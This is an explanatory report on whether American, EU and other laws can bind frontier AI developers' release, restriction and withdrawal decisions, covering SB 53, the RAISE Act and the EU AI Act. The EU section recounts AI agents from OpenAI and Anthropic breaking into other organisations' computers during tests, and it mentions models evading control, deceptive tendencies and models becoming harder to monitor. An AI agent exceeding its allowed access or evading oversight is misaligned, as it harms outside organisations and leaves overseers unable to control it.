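# Can Statutes Bind AI Developers' Deployment Decisions? Legal Powers, Proposals and the Limits of State Control

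## What is a deployment decision, and what does it mean for a law to bind it?

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model among the most capable that any developer has built. Frontier models write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms that do so, known as frontier developers, at five to ten. A deployment decision is a frontier developer's choice to release a new model, restrict it, withdraw it, withhold it, or use it inside the company. It is harder to say whether legislation can govern these decisions than it is for most products, because the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, writes the restrictions on its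 use and knows more than anyone else about what it can do.

### Weights, and who has a copy of them

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard printed the first ten weights of Llama 3 70b, a strong model that Meta had made public, and they were ordinary decimals such as 0.0005 and 0.0012. The code that combines the weights with a user's input was fewer than 300 lines long. As Howard (2024) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, training starts from random numbers, compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer, and repeats. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent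 experts. The resulting weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer's ability to reverse a deployment decision therefore depends mostly on who else has those files.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. Users reach the model through an application such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send it requests. The developer can tighten a filter, close an account or shut the service down for everyone. But it cannot take back answers that users already have, or easily undo distillation, in which another company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

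In an open-weight release the developer publishes the weights, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with R1 and Qwen. Sites that host the files can take them down, which hinders casual users, but people who have downloaded a copy can keep it, run it and pass it on. Later corrections reach only those who install them. The developer's safeguards (the training, filters and access rules that limit what a model will do and for whom) are also far easier to remove. Howard describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 that other programmers retrained in about 0.03% of the original training time. Its answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang contradicted those of the original.

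*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies use models this way to write code, run experiments and help design the next model, often in "helpful-only" versions built to comply with any request. The developer can stop this use at any time, because no outsider has access to the model or a copy of it. The effects are harder to reverse, because code the model wrote is already in the company's systems and research it sped up has already shaped its successor. Internal deployment is hard to oversee because outsiders see very little of it.

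Writers and statutes use "release" and "deployment" in different ways. Howard reserves "release" for handing over weights and code, and "deployment" for running a system that uses them. He criticised SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, for using both terms without defining them. The definition can determine whether a law applies. California's later statute, SB 53, expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

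### One model from training to withdrawal

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a hosted model, and its path in the summer of 2026 makes the sequence of decisions fairly easy to follow.

Training has no clear end, because developers alternate between adjusting a model and testing it until the results satisfy them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of Astra led it to announce on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Work inside the company had therefore begun before anyone had settled how dangerous the model was.

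On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result.

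Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to several tiers of ChatGPT customers and to API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the model also described stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for the company's own development work.

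The decision to release was OpenAI's. California law governed what the company had to publish when it deployed, because a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. Withdrawing a hosted model is ordinarily the developer's choice too, and is technically simple because the developer only has to stop serving requests. But a government may try to make that choice for the developer, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered the withdrawal of two models.

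A developer can also release a model only to some users, or with some uses blocked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released a later model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A legislator who treats deployment as a single yes-or-no choice will miss most of what developers decide, including who gets access and with which safeguards.

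### What the developer holds and what the state holds

The developer holds the weights, the servers or the contract for them, the safeguards, the test results and the staff who can interpret those results. Together these give it technical control, the practical ability to run, change, restrict or switch off the model. Even critics of developers' authority concede their advantage in knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, wants the businesses that use AI systems to have the last word on consequential actions within their own operations, yet grants that developers often know more than their customers about evaluation methods, training and the early signs of catastrophic risk. (Wang works for a company in Toronto, and the paper promotes a governance method from Wang's earlier work.)

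The state usually has none of these things. It has courts, licences, police powers, a large purchasing budget, and authority over the people, buildings and money within its territory. Its officials cannot take a model offline themselves, but its authority may extend to the engineers who can, the data centre and its power supply, and the company's bank accounts. Statutory control is a public authority's ability to use these means, under legislation, to determine what the holder of technical control does.

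### Duty, compliance and compulsion

People who say that a law binds a developer may mean that the developer has a legal duty, that it complies with that duty, or that the authority has the power of compulsion, meaning it could secure the outcome even if the developer resisted. Laws sometimes bind in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose a country passes a statute that lets a regulator order any developer to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours, with a single fine of $1 million for disobeying. A foreign developer serves its model from data centres abroad and earns $10 million a day from users in that country. The regulator issues the order and the local courts uphold it, but the firm ignores it and earns back the fine in under three hours. The firm has a legal duty to withdraw the model, but the state has failed to make it do so. If the statute also let the regulator freeze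 the firm's local bank accounts and block payments to it, the firm might well comply, even though its duty would be the same.

A different gap would open if the developer had published the weights a month earlier. It could obey the order in full by shutting down its own service and deleting its download page, but the model would keep running on other people's machines.

SB 53 is a milder case among enacted laws. Kwon and Casper find that it requires developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying evaluation data, and that it provides no independent way to verify the summaries. An official with a thin summary would therefore struggle to show what the company had left out. In *California SB 53*, the California Legislature (2025) stated that it intended to create more transparency and acknowledged that collective safety would "depend in part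 on frontier developers taking due care".

Compliance is easy to observe but probably also easy to misread, because a firm may have acted the same way without the law. OpenAI slowed Astra's release under its own framework. If a statute had required the same delay, the events would have looked identical, and observers might have credited the statute. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when such practices were still largely voluntary, so a law that turns those frameworks into obligations will start with a good deal of compliance it did not cause. The informative cases are those in which a firm wanted to do something other than what the law required, but they are rare, partly because a firm that expects to lose will usually comply before anyone forces it to.

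### The tools

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, by the figures that Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) give in *Mapping AI Policy*. The basic legal instruments available to them are much less numerous:

- A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report something, such as test results.
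- A prohibition forbids an act, such as releasing a model that fails a stated test.
- A licence is official permission for an act that the law otherwise forbids, often with conditions attached.
- An order is an official's binding instruction to a particular firm to do something or stop doing it.
- A penalty is a punishment for a breach, usually a fine and occasionally prison for individuals.
- An injunction is a court's command to act or refrain, and a firm that disobeys is in contempt of court.
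- Liability is the obligation to pay for harm that the developer's conduct or product has caused.

Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish interventions that prevent harm from those that respond to it. For deployment decisions, the distinction matters most when the decision is irreversible, as with an open-weight release. A licensing requirement can stop such a release, while liability can deter it if the developer expects to be caught and has the money to pay damages, but cannot retrieve the files once they are public.

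### Models, uses or companies

A legislature must also decide what triggers a law. Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven groups that a law might target, from chip makers through model developers to end users. For frontier AI, the dispute has mostly been over whether to regulate models with certain features, certain uses of models, or the companies that build them. Ball, a policy analyst who soon afterwards joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argue for regulating the companies.

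Their example of a law aimed at models is SB 1047. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, after an amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million. The bill used training computation as a proxy for danger, but the proxy soon looked poor. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. It is also contentious whether the count of operations should include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. A law could refer to dangerous capabilities directly, but then a developer could stay outside it by not looking for them. Some risks also don't lie in any one model. For example, a company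 may protect a valuable algorithm poorly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff.

Laws aimed at uses leave developers freer, at least formally. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some problems, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise in training, where a customer can neither see nor fix them. They also think such laws spread the burden too widely. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs or services. On their reading, an employer might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Howard had earlier recommended regulating deployed systems, including internal ones, but not the publication of weights, arguing that weights do no harm until somebody runs them. That is true, but after an open-weight release anyone could run the model, and a regulator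 would have to find thousands of deployers instead of one developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the law apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. They compare their approach to bank regulation. Regulators can examine drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight, so regulators watch the bank itself. A hosted model looks more like the bank's product, because its developer keeps altering it and attackers keep probing it.

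The approach also suits deployment decisions because it doesn't require a definition of "new model". A covered company could report regularly on the capabilities it has found, and separately report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whether it calls that decision a release, an update or an internal experiment. They leave open what else the law should require, listing possibilities from disclosure, through mandatory risk officers and outside auditors, to licences and continuous inspection, as in nuclear power.

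Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the line. They reply that courts and banking regulators have long treated firms under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few frontier developers. The second, which they regard as more serious, is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss those models. They admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. Capabilities may spread quickly. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

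## What do American federal and state laws require of a developer that releases a model?

As of early December 2026, no general American statute requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements with developers. California requires developers to publish safety information, and New York and Illinois will have similar laws in effect from the start of 2027. State legislatures have twice passed bills prohibiting the release of models that were too dangerous. California's governor vetoed the first, and New York removed the prohibition from the second about three months after its governor signed it. Older laws, such as export controls,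 can still apply to particular models.

### Voluntary federal testing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest thing to a general federal policy on releases, and it asks developers to cooperate. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power.

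*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (AGORA, 2026) gave several departments and agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with them on choosing those partners.

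The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may happen well before the public gets the model. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If officials found something alarming during the 30 days, they could tell the developer and urge it to wait, but they would need a separate legal power to stop the release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

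Declining to take part may be harder than the text suggests. TechTarget questions whether the process will be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or want federal contracts, and Mondaq suggests that a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. These pressures are probably real, but they are weaker for a company that doesn't need the government's business. They also give officials no legal claim against a developer that shares a model for three days and then releases it. Outsiders can't easily check how the framework operates because the administration kept it confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it.

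The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, also works by agreement with developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models, before and after their public release, for research and testing. The companies still decided whether to release the models.

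On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary, no statute requires companies to follow it and no court can enforce it. A company could therefore dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. A company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might face a deception claim under consumer protection law, but only over the false statement, and it could avoid the claim by announcing that it had left the accord.

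### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's wording. Under both laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training by the developer. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

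Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, but the basic report requires little detail. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which gives the text of the California law, lists items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Only large frontier developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators (independent organisations that test models or audit safety practices) took part. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or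 serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

Under the revenue threshold, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little could train one of the most capable models in the world and publish no risk assessment. The law would still prohibit it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, based on research spending, would cover such a company.

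The California and New York statutes both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A restricted release to partners who use the model for their own work would therefore normally count. Internal use does not count, but large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of its risks every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

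The developer can publish its report when it releases the model, so no outsider has to see the test results beforehand. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

After release, the developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require it to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition.

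### Can an official refuse?

Neither statute lets an official forbid a release because the model is dangerous. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), employees responsible for managing critical safety risks can ask a court for a temporary order against the company if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. The section on companies that break their own safety frameworks provides only for a penalty.

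New York created a more powerful regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can make rules to implement the act and may require developers to report or publish more than the statute lists. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the responsible agency in California has no broad power to make rules. But the additional requirements the act mentions all concern information, and a rule banning a class of models would be hard to describe as implementing a transparency law.

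One part of the New York law does resemble a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not the model's capabilities or risks. The statute states no ground for rejecting a complete filing from a company that has paid. A company that fails to file faces a daily civil penalty. The state may also take enforcement action against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

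Both statutes preserve remedies under other laws. An attorney general who wanted to stop a release might seek an injunction under a general law against unlawful or deceptive business practices, but would have to prove a breach that justified one. The attorney general would have few grounds for an injunction against a developer that had published an accurate report and followed its framework.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor could check claims that officials would otherwise have to trust. But if the audit only measures a company against its own framework, a company with a lenient framework can pass. The Paypers mentions no power for Illinois officials to block a release.

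Two further California bills deal with outside evaluators. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies that certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would set up a state register of AI auditors and impose rules of conduct on them. Neither bill would require developers to obtain a certificate or an audit before releasing a model.

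### The prohibition that dropped out

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further than any of these laws. It would have barred a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. The original text of the RAISE Act, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, resulting either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from conduct by a model, with no meaningful human intervention, that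 would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. By its own terms, the original act took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026, so the prohibition was apparently in force for eight days. The amendments then replaced the whole article and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

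| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Using a model or making it available to others, with exceptions for its development, evaluation and legal compliance | Making a model available to others, except mainly for development or evaluation |
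| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general prohibition; the developer must follow its own framework |
| Test results | Keep enough detail for others to repeat the tests | Publish summaries |
| Stolen weights | Report if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report if the theft leads to death or injury |
| What the attorney general can seek | Civil penalties and injunctions | Civil penalties |

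The meaning of "deploy" has changed. Under the 2025 text, a company that used a model to write its ordinary business software would probably have been deploying it, so the prohibition would have covered some internal use as well as public release.

Suppose a developer's tests show a model giving a biology student substantial help with a dangerous virus, and the company decides its filters are good enough. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general could have demanded the safety protocol with almost no redactions and asked a court to stop the release because the remaining risk was unreasonable. Under the amended act, the attorney general can ask whether the company published its report, told the truth and followed its framework. If it did all three, the act permits the release even if a judge would have considered it reckless.

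The 2025 text still fell well short of requiring approval before release. The developer would have judged first what was reasonable, and it had no duty to announce a release date or wait for a reply. To prevent a release, an attorney general would have had to learn of it, gather evidence and persuade a court before it happened. If the developer was publishing the weights, an injunction granted even a day late could have been almost useless.

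Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) recounts that critics called SB 1047 heavy-handed. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that missed them could give the public a false sense of security. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions from American policymakers. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which kept a computing threshold but dropped the prohibition. Newsom signed it, so his objection to selecting models by size can't have been decisive on its own. It may have mattered less to him when crossing the threshold triggered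 a duty to publish.

In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection has some merit. Courts have long asked whether a driver or a manufacturer took an unreasonable risk, but usually after an accident and with many earlier cases to guide them. A frontier developer would have had few precedents and no agreed way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and it would have faced large penalties if it guessed wrong. It might have withheld a useful model to be safe.

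Supporters of a prohibition can answer that the uncertainty exists whatever the law requires, and that the amended act leaves the company with the most to gain from release to resolve it. The original draft also limited the developer's responsibility when someone else used the model to cause harm. The harm would count against the developer only if its conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. The dispute is largely about whether a court could judge these things sensibly before anything had gone wrong. If it could, removing the prohibition gave up a real safeguard, but if not, the clause would have produced erratic decisions and requiring disclosure was probably the better approach.

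### Holding a company to its own framework

A disclosure law can still restrain a release indirectly. California and New York require a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

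Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model with a certain hacking ability until outside experts have tested the model's safeguards. Before SB 53, a company that broke such a promise would mainly have faced bad publicity. Now, if it releases the model before the test, California's attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with its own framework.

How much these laws constrain a company depends on what it promised in its own framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A commitment to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be very hard to break. New York requires a description "in detail", which may make evasive drafting riskier, but it sets no minimum level of safety either.

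The company can also change its framework without anyone's consent. Under both laws, it must publish a materially modified framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, but no official has to find the justification convincing. As the statutes are worded, a company could apparently remove an inconvenient condition, release the model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later. It would still have to publish a transparency report by the release, summarising the steps it had taken under the framework, so an attentive reader might notice that something was missing.

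A developer can drop even a prominent commitment, as Anthropic did when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker precautions could keep going and set the pace, which might make the world less safe. The argument is plausible, but it applies most strongly in a close race, when a company will also be most tempted to cut corners. The revised policy puts more weight on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

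SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent the change. The pledge may not have been in the document that California can enforce. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the statute and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A developer can therefore make modest commitments in the framework it files under the law and more ambitious ones elsewhere, which it can break without a penalty for non-compliance. It still can't safely misrepresent the voluntary ones, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

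Revising a statutory framework also exposes the company to scrutiny, because it must explain the change publicly, and employees, customers and legislators can compare the two versions. Neither statute provides that a later amendment excuses an earlier breach. If a company released a model in March in violation of its framework and rewrote the framework in April, the attorney general could still sue over the March release. The duty to comply is therefore most useful against a company that breaks its commitments through haste or carelessness, or in the hope that nobody will notice. It is much less useful against a company that is willing to change its commitments openly before it acts.

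## What can the European Union, China and other governments order?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. No American statute on frontier models gives an official that power. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026 but, as far as was publicly known in early December, had only asked developers questions. China requires companies that offer a chatbot to the public to carry out a security assessment and file with the state. Other governments rely mostly on guidance and on agencies whose mandates predate frontier models.

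### The models that the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning the developers that put them on the European market. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the examples. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

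The European Commission says that a developer must notify the authorities when it knows that it is building such a model. The developer does not have to wait for permission to release the model. According to EUbusiness, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so enforcement against some older models will start later.

### From a question to a withdrawal

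The Commission's powers come in three steps. In the first, under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it can demand the documents the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It needs no evidence of a breach. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask it to send a request, if the panel gives good reasons. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office, the department of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. The developer makes its case in its reply, with no separate hearing at this stage.

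The second step is an evaluation of the model itself. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can conduct one if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then require access to the model and appoint outside experts to test it.

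On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which clarified how much access it can demand. It can ask for the weights, the source code and the model's hosting infrastructure, with up to as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. California's officials, by comparison, receive only summaries. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence and may get to explain its internal testing in a structured dialogue, but the regulation gives it no veto over the evaluation.

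*Article 93* contains the third step. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a request is in effect an order, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply. If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

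Under the article, the Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for requesting a withdrawal, even though that is much more drastic. A developer facing withdrawal without a prior evaluation would presumably argue that the order was disproportionate, since the Act demands more evidence for a milder measure.

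The developer generally has a right to be heard before any of these measures. Article 94 of the Act (unofficial copy in Springlex, 2024) gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure. Under the separate procedure for fines, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file.

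The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show urgency due to the risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding (one that holds on first examination) that the developer has broken the Act.

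This is the closest European equivalent to the injunction in New York's abandoned 2025 text, and an official can issue it without going to court. But its legal basis may be open to challenge, and no court has settled the question. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a power to block a release is more than a detailed arrangement, and that only the EU's legislature could have created it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only specifies how to do so in an emergency.

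### What signatories of the Code of Practice have promised

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

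In the safety chapter, each signatory commits to defining in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, using tiers based largely on a model's capabilities. It promises to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must reduce them before going further. That can mean holding back the release, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling the model. The company then adds safeguards and reassesses the risks.

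On paper, the Code goes further than California's law because it prescribes what must follow from a bad result. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether a model exceeds that limit. A restricted release like Astra's, for example, can be consistent with the Code if the company finds that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

In principle, the Commission can dispute such a finding. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release, and the Commission can follow up with questions or an evaluation. It is less clear whether it has the staff and equipment to contradict a developer. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on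 developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for instance on computing power and test results.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission had spent the previous year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In late July 2026, just before its powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to computers at three organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before the public.

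The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply the information, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information". By contrast, companies can ignore a simple request under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as Mondaq explains.

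By October the Commission was seeking information about the hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

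Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings against both companies, though these may not start until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So far the Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92, no request for a withdrawal and no fine under these rules. To prepare for evaluations, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser and, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

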